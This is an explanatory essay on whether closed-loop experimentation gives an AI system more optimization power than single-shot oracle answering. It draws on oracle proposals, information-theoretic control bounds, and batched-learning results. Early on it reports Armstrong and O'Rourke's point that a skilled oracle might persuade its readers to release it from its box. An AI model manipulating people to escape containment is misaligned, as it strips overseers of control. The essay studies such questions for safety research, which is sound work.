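# Closed-Loop Experimentation and Single-Shot Answering: How Feedback Changes an AI System's Optimization Power

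## What separates an answer from an experiment

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The *Oracle AI* encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea at length. The idea is appealing because a system much cleverer than its makers might pursue goals they never intended, and a system that can only answer questions has fewer ways to do so.

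Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly sealed oracle can change the world, because people read its answers and act on them, and that a sufficiently skilled one might persuade its readers to let it out. In their formal model of a plain oracle, the system receives a question, picks one output from a set, and the process ends. The system observes nothing between the question and the answer. This output is a single-shot answer, which the system completes before it sees any result of acting on it. A reward may come later, such as when a stock it named has gone up or down a week after the answer, but that reward can only improve future answers.

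### From adviser to experimenter

People have proposed using oracles for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, and gave the example of a funder unsure which of a million possible AI safety projects to back. The oracle names one team, and the funder pays for that team and another drawn at random, then judges after a year which did better. One entrant suggested asking an oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field, so that readers could have the ideas early. In both schemes, the oracle's part ends once it has named the team or written the posts, and people do any testing.

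OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed a similar division of labour without using the word "oracle". OpenAI planned to train AI systems to do alignment research while its human researchers spent increasing amounts of time reviewing the output, because it considered judging such research much easier than producing it. Language models seemed suitable partly because they are not independent agents by default. Many of the tasks also consist of writing text or code, which does not require unrestricted internet access. The plan anticipated systems that would implement and study new techniques as well as propose them, but it did not describe how a system would turn a proposal into a tested result.

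A year later, that step had become central. OpenAI announced the goal of a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible, explained the plan in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike divided the work into two groups. The first is the ordinary machine-learning engineering of implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The second is vaguer and includes deciding which experiments are worth running. He wanted AI systems to take over 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, which he thought could multiply research output up to a thousandfold. An early task would be to align the next version of the system, which could then take on harder problems.

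Leike told Filan that such a system did not need long-run goals. A general recipe would chain together small tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, or reading the results and suggesting what to do next. For each task, the model would only have to get the next few thousand tokens (fragments of words) right. Filan objected that nobody can sensibly decide what to do next without knowing the larger aim. Leike agreed but said the aim could go into the prompt, while training would still reward each small step by itself.

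Each task in the recipe is a question with an answer, so an oracle could do any one of them. Chaining the tasks doesn't change any individual call to the model, but the chain as a whole performs closed-loop experimentation, which means choosing each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. For example, the result of Tuesday's experiment helps determine what runs on Wednesday.

### Searching in the head and searching in the world

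The claim examined here is that the important change occurs when an AI system can search against the world, trying things and keeping what works. Someone has to run the experiments, but on this view it matters little whether the system does it or someone else does. The more usual distinction is between an oracle, which only answers questions, and an agent, which acts.

The difference between talking and acting can look small, as a discussion among entrants to Armstrong's contest shows. One entrant proposed that an oracle predict which action a human committee would recommend, and that a machine then carry it out. Another proposed that an oracle predict the most useful message people could send to their past selves, which people would then read. The first entrant remarked that the schemes were nearly the same, except that the first sent its output directly to machinery, which was faster, while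 the second sent it through a human being.

Any search produces candidates, judges them and keeps the better ones. An answer and an experiment differ in where the judgement comes from. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, examined enormous numbers of positions before each move. Its program contained the complete rules of chess, so playing the moves on a real board would not have corrected its calculation of the positions they led to. A language model that weighs forty ways of training a network and recommends one is also searching, but its representation of the subject is much poorer. A single error in that representation may distort all forty judgements, and further reasoning may not expose it. Running all forty allows them to be judged by their measured results instead of the model's predictions.

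Search inside a model can be long and elaborate and still consist entirely of predictions. For example, the committee in the contest entry could ask what would happen after each of many possible next actions, compare the predicted consequences and choose an action.

Whether a system is boxed is a poor guide to which kind of search it is doing. A system that trains a small network inside a sealed sandbox is searching against the world, because it has to observe how the trained network behaves. An oracle whose advice a government follows may change a great deal outside its box without ever observing the results.

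There are two objections to treating feedback as the important difference between an answer and an experiment. The first is that a system that knows enough might predict the results of most experiments, so it would gain little by running them. This objection bears directly on optimization power because it concerns how much the loop adds to what a system can achieve. The second is that permission to act matters regardless of feedback, because a person who reviews a proposal before it is carried out can refuse it. This concerns who can stop the system, which doesn't bear directly on optimization power.

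### A unit for the comparison

Optimization power is a measure of how improbable a result at least as good would have been without the optimizer. It comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To calculate it, one first ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. One then needs a baseline, a probability for each outcome when no optimizer is at work. Given the outcome that actually occurred, one adds up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and of everything ranked equal or higher, and converts the total into bits:

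optimization power of outcome *x* = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*, under the baseline)

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 possible training recipes, all different in quality, and the baseline is a random draw. The chance of drawing the best recipe is one in 1,024, so a system that finds it scores 10 bits. The chance of drawing a recipe at least as good as the 32nd best is 32 in 1,024, or one in 32, so a system that finds the 32nd best scores 5 bits. Each additional bit halves the chance of doing as well at random. When an action could lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) averages their scores, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

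The figure depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose any competent engineer would discard all but 64 of the recipes at a glance, and the best recipe is among those 64. Finding it is then worth 6 bits against a random draw from the 64. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. Yudkowsky observes that people shift the baseline this way without noticing, so a solution that is obvious to a human hardly seems an achievement, however rarely a random process would produce it. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is the whole difficulty, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A comparison between an oracle and an experimenter therefore has to use the same baseline for both.

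The ranking matters as much, and it has to come from somewhere other than the result. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has about one chance in a billion of appearing. If we drew up the ranking after the tosses and put the sequence that appeared alone at the top, we would credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. The ranking also records only the order of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. With three equally likely outcomes, the second best scores about 0.6 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers fixing this with numerical utilities, which are scores for how good each outcome is, but finds the fix seriously flawed because anyone can push the optimization score towards zero by adding a terrible outcome that never happens.

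A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials and how many of them had to happen one after another. This is the formula's most awkward gap for comparing answers with experiments. One system may reach 10 bits by thinking once and another after forty attempts, and the formula gives both the same score. That is reasonable for a measure of results, but anyone who wants to know what produced the bits has to record the attempts separately.

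### Bits out, bits back, and rounds

Output bandwidth is the number of bits a system can send out in one answer or action. A yes/no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list of 32 carries five, and naming one project in a million takes about 20. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a designer who trusts no message longer than 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, whose answer takes 10 bits to specify. A page of free text with 3,000 characters, written in an alphabet of 32 symbols, could in principle carry 15,000 bits.

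Feedback bandwidth is the number of bits of information about the world that the system gets from each round. A pass/fail test provides at most one bit, and a score with 1,024 distinguishable levels provides at most 10. The actual amount can be lower, and it is zero if the system was already certain of the result, regardless of how long the output is.

A round is one cycle of choosing a set of experiments, running them and getting the results back. Experiments within a round cannot depend on each other's results. Twenty experiments make one round if they are launched together, but twenty rounds if each is chosen after the previous result. Rounds can also take a long time. Leike told Filan that big pre-training runs, the expensive first stage of building a language model, usually take a few months. If each round needs such a run, only a handful fit in a year.

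These quantities are easy to confuse because real proposals tend to restrict several at once. The "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list, is named for its limited output. But the version in Armstrong's contest also receives no further questions until the end of the episode, when its reward is settled, so the questioner cannot report a result or even clarify a term. If such an oracle turned out to be of little use, the cause could be the short list, the lack of follow-up questions, or both.

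The table compares four arrangements on these quantities. It counts only feedback that arrives while the system is working on the problem, so it excludes anything learned in training.

| Arrangement | Output bandwidth | Feedback bandwidth | Rounds | Where the search happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no oracle | 1 bit | None | None | Inside the model |
| Oracle that writes free text | Thousands of bits per page | None | None | Inside the model |
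| Oracle whose suggested experiments people run and report back | Thousands of bits per page | From 1 bit (it worked or it failed) to a full written report | Few, at the pace of the people and the experiments | Inside the model and against the world |
| AI that runs its own experiments | Thousands of bits of code and settings | From a single score to complete logs | Many, at the pace of the experiments and the available computing power | Inside the model and against the world |

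An oracle that answers in free text can output thousands of times as much as one that answers only yes or no, but neither gets any feedback. An oracle with human experimenters has the same permissions as the free-text oracle, since both write text for people to read. The only difference is that the experimenters report back what happened.

When an AI runs its own experiments, it can send and receive the same number of bits per round as when people run them. But nobody has to read a proposal before it runs, so the next round can begin as soon as the last one finishes. Current systems already work this way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let nine AI agents submit as many attempts as they liked over 800 cumulative hours, and each attempt received a score.

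If an AI's optimization power depends mainly on permission to act, it should increase most when the AI takes over the experiments from people. If it depends mainly on feedback, most of the increase should come earlier, when people start reporting results to an oracle that still only writes. A large increase at the later step would be harder to interpret, because an AI that runs its own experiments also completes many more rounds in the same time.

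## How much control one bit of observation can buy

Feedback bandwidth counts the bits that come back from each round, but not how much a system can do with them. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, limits how much each bit can help. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system it controls, as a toaster on a timer does, while a closed-loop controller measures first and acts on the reading. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that each bit a controller gathers lets it reduce a system's uncertainty by at most one bit beyond the most it could achieve open-loop.

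### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

The theorem describes a single step. *X* is the state of the world at the start, *A* is the action, and *Y* is the state afterwards, which depends on *X*, *A* and perhaps chance. A policy is a rule for choosing the action. Under a blind policy, the action is independent of *X*, for example because it is always the same or is decided by a coin toss. Under a sighted policy, the action depends on *X*.

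The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when one state is certain, and 5 bits when 32 states are equally likely. A policy succeeds, for the purposes of the theorem, to the extent that the world ends up with less entropy than it had at the start. Writing ΔH for the reduction H(X) − H(Y), the theorem is:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

ΔH_blind is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. It reflects how far the world settles into fewer states without any observation. For example, a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, whether or not anyone knows where it started.

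I(X;A) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which equals H(X) − H(X|A). It is the average number of bits an onlooker would learn about the starting state by seeing the action. Because the formula uses the action and not the sensor reading, a reading that the controller ignores adds nothing to I(X;A).

A later paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, contains a short proof. Take a sighted policy and consider only the occasions on which it chose one particular action, *a*. The choice of *a* is evidence about the state, so on these occasions the state follows its own distribution, P(X | A = a). But the policy did the same thing on every one of them, exactly as a blind policy would have done. It therefore cannot have removed more than ΔH_blind:

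H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ ΔH_blind

Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty about the outcome on average, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem. The proof treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones, where the observation determines which one is used. ΔH_blind has to cover every starting distribution because P(X | A = a) could be any of them.

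Some controllers reach the limit. Suppose the world is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only actions are to leave it alone or flip it. A policy that acts without observing the bit leaves it as uncertain as before. A policy that observes the bit and flips it only when it is 1 always ends with 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor misreads the bit 11 per cent of the time, the reading carries only half a bit of information, and acting on it removes half a bit of uncertainty.

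Other controllers don't use all the information they measure. One of Touchette and Lloyd's examples is a device that measures an object's position and moves it back towards zero by the measured distance. If the position and the measurement error follow bell curves of equal width, the reading carries half a bit of information about the position. But the device leaves the uncertainty about the position unchanged, because the measurement error adds as much uncertainty as the correction removes. With the same sensor, moving the object by only half the measured distance reduces the uncertainty by the full half-bit, because it gives the noisy reading the right weight.

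### A guessing game with five bits

The value of an observation can also depend on what the observer already knows. In one game, a computer draws a secret string of five bits, with all 32 strings equally likely, and a player submits a string. The computer outputs 00000 if the two strings match and its secret string otherwise. The player knows these rules and wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

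A blind player should submit any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 if the secret string was 00000 or 11111, a chance of 2 in 32. Each of the other 30 strings keeps its chance of 1 in 32, so the output entropy is about 4.94 bits, only slightly below the initial 5 bits. A player who can see the first few bits should copy them and fill the rest with 1s. Each additional bit the player sees doubles the chance of a match.

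| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy, in bits | Reduction from the latest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.938 | – |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.851 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.637 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.108 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.829 | 1.28 |
| 5 | Certain | 0 | 2.83 |

The first bit removes less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty and the fifth removes nearly three bits. The theorem allows this because it limits only the total reduction, not the reduction from each bit. In this game ΔH_blind is 1 bit. A blind player reaches it when the secret string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, because submitting 11111 turns both into 00000. The ceiling for a player who sees all five bits is therefore 6 bits, and the player removes 5. For a player who sees one bit, the ceiling is 2 bits, and the player removes only 0.15.

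Because this ceiling is so loose, it is hard to infer from a result how much information the player had. Someone who saw the entropy fall from 5 bits to 2.83 could conclude only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, when the player had seen four. A better test uses only secret strings that end in 1. The same player then removes all 4 bits of starting entropy, which proves that at least 3 bits of information went into the choice.

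Seeing the bits doesn't guarantee a gain either. A player could look at the whole secret string and submit it with every bit flipped. The submission would carry all five bits of information about the secret but never match it, so the output entropy would stay at 5 bits, slightly worse than the result of blind guessing.

A small change to the rules shows how much the measured benefit of observation depends on the baseline. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and the player knows the secret is one of two equally likely strings. A blind player guesses right half the time, so the output entropy is about 3.48 bits. A player who sees the single bit that distinguishes the two strings always guesses right, so the output entropy is zero. One bit of observation therefore reduces the output entropy by about 3.48 bits compared with a blind player facing the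 same secret.

The theorem still holds, because its baseline is the best that a blind player could do from *any* starting point, including one where the player already knows the secret. In that case there is no entropy to remove and none gets added, so the blind reduction is zero. The sighted player's reduction from 1 bit to zero is then exactly what the theorem allows. But the one-for-one limit does not apply when an AI system gets the same problem with and without experimental results, which is how people usually make the comparison.

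### A password worth a million bits

John Wentworth, who studies the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured that observing *n* more bits lets a system perform at most *n* more bits of optimization. This rule would have applied to goals as well as to predictability.

His definition of optimization borrows from the theory of communication channels. A system receives a randomly chosen goal and acts on it. Its score is the mutual information between goal and outcome, meaning how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone, when the system acts in whichever way makes that amount highest. A system that can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 distinguishable outcomes on request scores 10 bits.

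Wentworth's first example fitted the conjecture. The outcome is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the action and an observable bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The outcome is 0 when the action and the bit are the same and 1 when they differ. A system that can't see the bit has no influence, because the outcome is 50/50 whatever it does. A system that sees the bit can copy it to produce a 0 or submit the opposite to produce a 1, so one bit of observation gives it one bit of control.

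The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but has a random 50-bit password. The sender submits a message together with a password. If the password is right, the channel outputs the whole message. If it is wrong, the channel outputs 0. A sender who has to guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so on average about 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or roughly a billionth of a bit, gets through. A sender who has seen the password gets a million bits through. Fifty bits of observation have therefore added about a million bits of control, so the conjecture is false.

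As in the guessing game, most of the gain comes from the last bits the sender learns. A sender who knows 30 bits of the password and guesses the other 20 gets about one bit through on average. Learning those 20 bits raises the average to a million.

The discussion that followed did not settle whether any general limit exists. One rough argument suggests that observing *n* bits can multiply control by at most 2ⁿ. A blind system could guess the bits and would be right at least once in 2ⁿ attempts on average, so it should keep at least 1/2ⁿ of the sighted system's control. The password example fits this limit, since knowing 50 bits multiplies control by about 2⁵⁰. The XOR example does not fit, because control rises from zero to one bit. Guessing is useless there because an onlooker cannot distinguish the outcome of a right guess from that of a wrong one.

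The counterexample is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because the two results measure different things. Their theorem is about how predictable the outcome becomes. A sender with a wrong password gets 0 every time, which is already perfectly predictable, so knowing the password cannot make the outcome more predictable. Wentworth's definition is about how closely the outcome follows an arbitrary goal. With a wrong password, the output is 0 whichever message the sender wanted to send, so the sender scores almost nothing.

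A third bound makes the 50 bits reappear. *Do-Divergence* compares a policy with a blind copy of itself, which takes the same actions equally often but without regard to the observations. The comparison uses KL divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(outcomes of the policy ‖ outcomes of its blind copy) ≤ I(action; observation)

A sender with one fixed message always gets it through with the password, while the blind copy gets it through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The divergence is therefore 50 bits, exactly the information in the password. It is also 50 bits of optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense, if delivery ranks highest and the blind copy is the baseline. The million bits measure how many different messages the sender can choose from once it has the password.

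The same reasoning applies to the laboratory with 1,024 training recipes. If a blind copy of the system would pick the best recipe once in 1,024 attempts, a system that always picks it must have at least 10 bits of information about which recipe is best. Those bits can come from training or from an experiment, so an oracle that names the best recipe without testing anything is still following a sighted policy. An experiment can add only the bits that the oracle doesn't already have, though the password example shows that lacking a few bits may greatly limit what a system can achieve.

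### Whether locks are a special case

One participant in the discussion thought the password example was a bit of a cheat, because people design locks so that a short key has a large effect. The participant argued that the world as a whole doesn't seem to work this way, because otherwise some tiny formula or gesture could produce massive results, as in magic.

The reply was that a little knowledge often does let people do a great deal. Maxwell's equations fit on a postcard and make electronics possible. Knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, lets people produce huge amounts of fertiliser and explosives.

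The objector answered that both examples concern the laws of nature, while the conjecture concerns the state of the world. Someone who runs the Haber process still has to know what is in each tank and how pure it is, and the amount they have to know grows roughly in proportion to the output. The laws are short only because they compress the results of all the experiments people inferred them from.

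A later attempt to refute the password example ended in accepting it, provided that the world is already set up to allow such control. The attempt used a model world made of reversible operations on bits, and counted its rules as part of what the controller has to know. Without compression, the rules and the password together always took more bits to write down than the controller could control. With one type of operation, for example, the rules needed four addresses for each bit under control. But real knowledge is compressed, so a few bits can control many. Someone who steals an online game account needs the login details and some idea of how to play, but not the game's source code.

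That condition seems right, but the objection is less reassuring than it first appears because research laboratories are full of things that people have already set up. A training program with one wrong setting may produce nothing useful, and correcting that setting puts thousands of lines of working code and a large computing cluster to use. An error message that identifies the setting works much like a password. In other research problems, each of a hundred settings may make a small, separate contribution to quality, so learning the right value of one brings only a small gain.

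### Aiming at a goal

Most people use "optimization" to mean getting an outcome that somebody wants, and a predictable outcome can be a bad one. But replacing entropy with expected utility, the average score of the outcomes, makes the Touchette-Lloyd bound useless, because the baseline allows the blind policy its most favourable starting point. With expected utility, that is whichever single state best suits the action. In the password example, the blind sender could start in a world where its guess is correct, and no sighted policy could improve on that.

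An extension of the theorem from August 2026 uses a goal distribution instead, which specifies how often each outcome should occur. A policy's loss is the KL divergence between the goal distribution and the outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the possible states. The goal can be a single outcome, such as finishing a task, or a mixture of outcomes. In poker, for example, the best play with a fairly strong hand may be to raise, call and fold in certain proportions, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Measuring success by low entropy would reward playing the same way every time.

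The baseline is a "blurred" version of the policy, which takes each action as often as before but without looking:

loss of the blurred policy − loss of the policy ≤ I(state; action) + correction

The blurred version may also keep some of the original information. The mutual-information term then measures only the additional information that the full policy has. This suits comparing an oracle and an experimenter that share the same training when only the experimenter sees new results.

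A variation on the password example shows why the bound needs a correction term. In this version there are 1,024 passwords, and the system enters the right one half the time and a random wrong one otherwise. Its entries carry about 4 bits of information about the password. The blurred version succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so its loss is 10 bits, while the system's loss is 1 bit. The difference is 9 bits, so the correction has to cover at least the 5 bits that the information doesn't account for. For a policy that always achieves its goal, the correction is zero.

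An example shows what the extension adds. Someone has an errand to run, and there is a 50 per cent chance of rain. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home, and the goal is to go out with an umbrella if it rains and without one if it doesn't. Without any information about the weather, the best policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. Someone who makes the right choice 99 per cent of the time has a loss of about 0.01 bits. The extension proves that this person must have some information about the weather, and that someone who always chose correctly would need at least 1 bit.

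The original theorem measures control by how predictable the outcome becomes, so it cannot establish even that the person who succeeds 99 per cent of the time looked out of the window. Staying at home every time always fails, so this blind policy removes the full bit of uncertainty about the outcome. The successful person removes only 0.92 bits because they occasionally make a mistake.

The extension also includes a method for calculating the smallest loss a blind policy can achieve, provided that every outcome the goal requires can result from some action. The method starts by giving every action the same probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that better produce the desired outcomes. The blind baseline in the original theorem is harder to calculate in general because it involves every possible starting distribution. The extension is new and has had far less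 scrutiny than the theorem of 2000, and language models helped substantially with its proofs.

### When observations arrive over several steps

All these bounds describe one observation followed by one action. Adding up the mutual information from repeated steps would count some of it twice. A controller that reads the same unchanged dial again learns nothing new. Its own past actions also leave it with some information about the present state, even if it has stopped looking. Touchette and Lloyd deal with this by measuring everything relative to the history of earlier actions:

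ΔH at step *t* ≤ ΔH_blind at step *t* + I(state at *t*; action at *t* | earlier actions)

Only information that is new at each step now counts towards the limit.

Some systems need a constant supply of information to stay under control. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), an equation whose values vary chaotically for some settings of *r*. Two nearby values move apart by a factor of 2^λ per step on average, so uncertainty about the current value grows by λ bits per step. A controller that can make only small changes to *r* cannot hold the value near a target without observing it, and needs at least λ bits of information per step to do so. In a simulation, the values settled near the target when the controller was turned on at step 50 and became unstable again as soon as it was turned off at step 150.

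A precise first measurement can't replace this supply. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, knowing the initial value to one part in 1,024 provides 10 bits, and the growing uncertainty uses them up in ten steps. A single-shot plan for such a system eventually fails, no matter how well its author understood the equation. But a password or the identity of the best training recipe doesn't change, so information about it stays useful.

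Acting well over many steps also requires information about how the world responds to actions. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much of this information an optimal policy contains. They assume a world with *n* states and *m* actions, where every possible way for the actions to move the world between states is equally likely beforehand. Learning a fixed policy that is optimal for some reward that is not the same everywhere then provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world. For 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits, the same amount needed to pick one of the four actions for each state.

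An oracle could write out such a policy as a single answer, with an instruction for each state. People could follow it by checking the state at every step, without consulting the oracle again. The people would then close the loop, but the oracle would need all 200 bits about the world before it answered. An experimenter could start without those bits and learn them by trying actions and watching the results.

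Like Yudkowsky's formula, the bounds don't account for the number of trials. They treat a large batch of measurements the same as a series in which each result is used to choose the next measurement, even if the series needs far fewer measurements.

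## Why the number of rounds matters

A laboratory wants to find the highest learning rate, which controls how far a neural network's parameters move at each training step, that does not make training collapse. It has 1,024 settings in increasing order and knows that the lowest one works. Each test is a short training run at one setting. If the run succeeds, the limit is at or above that setting, and if it collapses, the limit is below it.

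A laboratory that must run all its tests at once needs 1,023 of them, one for every setting except the lowest. If it left one out, it could not tell whether the limit was at that setting or one place lower. With two rounds, it can first test every 32nd setting, which takes 31 runs and narrows the limit to a block of 32 settings. Another 31 runs inside that block then find the limit. With ten rounds, it can run one test per round at the middle of the remaining range, halving the range each time.

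In general, *k* tests divide the remaining range into *k* + 1 parts, so *r* rounds of *k* tests can distinguish (k + 1)ʳ settings, and this number must be at least 1,024.

| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

The second round saves 961 tests. The next eight rounds together save only 52 more.

All four schedules end with the same 10 bits of information about the limit, but they differ in how many tests it takes to collect those bits. In one large batch, most results repeat what other results show, because a success at setting 600 makes every run below 600 redundant. Each of the 1,023 runs contributes less than a hundredth of a bit on average, while each run in the ten-round search contributes a whole bit. (A run that reported more than success or failure could contribute more.)

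Extra rounds give no advantage if the laboratory can ask a different kind of question. Suppose it numbers the settings from 0 to 1,023 in binary and has a test that can reveal any one of the limit's ten digits. It can then find the limit in a single round of ten tests, one for each digit. A training run at one learning rate can't reveal a digit this way. Finding the last digit, for example, would mean testing whether the limit is one of the 512 odd-numbered settings. Such tests are possible in other problems. To find one contaminated sample among 1,024, a technician can number the samples in binary and, for each of the ten digits, mix drops from all the samples that have a 1 in that place. The ten mixtures can be prepared and tested together, and the results identify the contaminated sample.

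If the technician can test only one sample at a time, extra rounds again help little. Each clean result rules out only one sample, so the search can take up to 1,023 tests whatever the order, and averages about 512 if the technician stops on finding the contaminated sample. Guessing a password is the same kind of search if the guesser learns only whether each guess was right. Waiting for results therefore helps when some available test would rule out many possibilities and the earlier results determine which test that is.

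### Exponential gaps

The learning-rate search is a standard example in active learning, the study of programs that choose which examples people label for them. Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, compares such a program with one that receives labels for random examples. Both have to find the point on a line where the labels change from 0 to 1, and every label is correct. The program with random examples needs a number of labels that grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the final error rate allowed. The program that chooses can collect the same number of examples without labels, sort them and search by halving, so it needs only about log(1/ε) labels. For an error rate of one in 1,000, that is roughly 10 labels instead of 1,000. Researchers call this gap exponential because the larger number grows exponentially with the smaller one.

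A gap of this kind also appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compares a batch learner, which must fix its whole dataset in advance, with an online learner, which sees results as they arrive. The comparison favours the batch learner in several ways. It gets the best dataset anyone could choose for that class of problems. Each query returns the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, so none needs repeating. The learner also knows that the long-run value of the best course of action is a weighted sum of known features, and has to find only the weights.

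Even so, Zanette proves that the batch learner sometimes needs about (1/(1 − γ))ᵈ queries. The online learner needs *d* + 1 queries. Here *d* is the number of features, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step the reward is delayed.

In the proof, a learner chooses between one action with a known return and a vast range of others. Only a tiny region of those others could contain a reward, and the learner has to find out whether it does. The region's location is hidden, but actions outside it provide clues, because the chance of moving to the next state depends on how closely the action points towards the region. One action along each of *d* axes is enough to locate the region, and one more checks for the reward.

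A batch learner can collect the same clues, but it has to decide where to look for the reward before reading them, so it has to cover the whole space. For *d* = 11 and γ = 0.99, Zanette's lower bound for a batch learner is more than 5.6 million queries, while the online learner uses 12. The online learner's first 11 queries don't depend on each other, so it needs only two rounds. Zanette constructed this problem to be hard for batch learners, and the proof doesn't show how often real problems resemble it.

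Two rounds are not always enough. In *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), Balkanski and Singer consider how to choose a limited number of items from a list of *n*. Adding an item never reduces the value of a set, but it adds less to a large set than to a smaller set within it. Choosing people to receive free samples can work this way, because some of them share friends. Each test measures the value of one set, and each round can contain many tests, up to a number polynomial in *n* (at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³).

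With one round, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value. Balkanski and Singer's method guarantees nearly a third of that value with about log *n* rounds, but no method can guarantee even 1/log *n* of it with fewer than log *n* / (12 log log *n*) rounds.

Their method measures random sets in each round. If these score well, it keeps the best one. Otherwise, it discards the items that add little to a random set. Each discard removes a large share of the remaining items, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of items, as in binary search.

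An older method adds the single best item in each round and reaches 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best value, but it needs as many rounds as there are items to choose. Later methods come within ε of 63 per cent in about (log *n*)/ε² rounds, according to Li, Liu and Vondrák (2020), in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*. They also prove that the number of rounds must become polynomial in *n* as the guarantee approaches 63 per cent, so the last few percentage points can take many more rounds.

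### Small gaps

Doctors testing two treatments gain little by waiting for each patient's result before treating the next, compared with treating patients in a few large groups. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, study this as a two-armed bandit, a problem in which each choice brings an uncertain reward, named after slot machines. They measure regret, the expected benefit that patients lose because some of them get the worse treatment.

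For *T* patients in *M* batches, the worst-case regret of their policy grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no policy with *M* batches can improve on this rate. The table shows the rate for a million patients, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | For a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
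| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| One per patient | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

With a single batch, the results arrive too late to change any patient's treatment, so regret grows in proportion to the number of patients, here a million. Adding a second batch again brings most of the improvement, and with four or five batches, regret is close to what it would be if patients were treated one at a time.

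The policy gives each treatment to half of the first batch and then applies a statistical test. If one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If not, the policy repeats the comparison on a larger batch. Everyone in the last batch gets whichever treatment has done better so far, since no later patients remain who could benefit from further information.

The batches have to grow because a few patients are enough to detect a large difference between the treatments, but detecting a small one takes many. Five equal batches would work badly because a tenth of all patients would get the worse treatment in the first batch alone, even if the other treatment were obviously better.

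Doctors might also want to do nearly as well as a patient-by-patient policy for every difference between the treatments, not only in the worst case. This stricter standard takes about log *T* batches, or roughly a dozen for a million patients. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) reports similar requirements for any number of treatments, about log *T* batches for the stricter standard and about log log *T* for the worst case.

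The gap is also small when the aim is only to identify the best of *n* treatments and the experimenter already knows how much better it is than the second best. *PAC Best Arm Identification Under a Deadline* (2021) cites a lower bound on the number of patients needed, which includes a factor of log *n* for one round, log log *n* for two and log log log *n* for three. With 1,024 treatments and logarithms to base 2, these factors are 10, 3.3 and 1.7.

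But according to the paper, such results leave out the main advantage of adapting, which is that an experimenter can respond to how difficult the problem turns out to be. Detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 100 times as many patients as detecting a difference of ten points. A trial with one round has to be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters, while a trial with several rounds can stop early if the difference is large.

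### No gap

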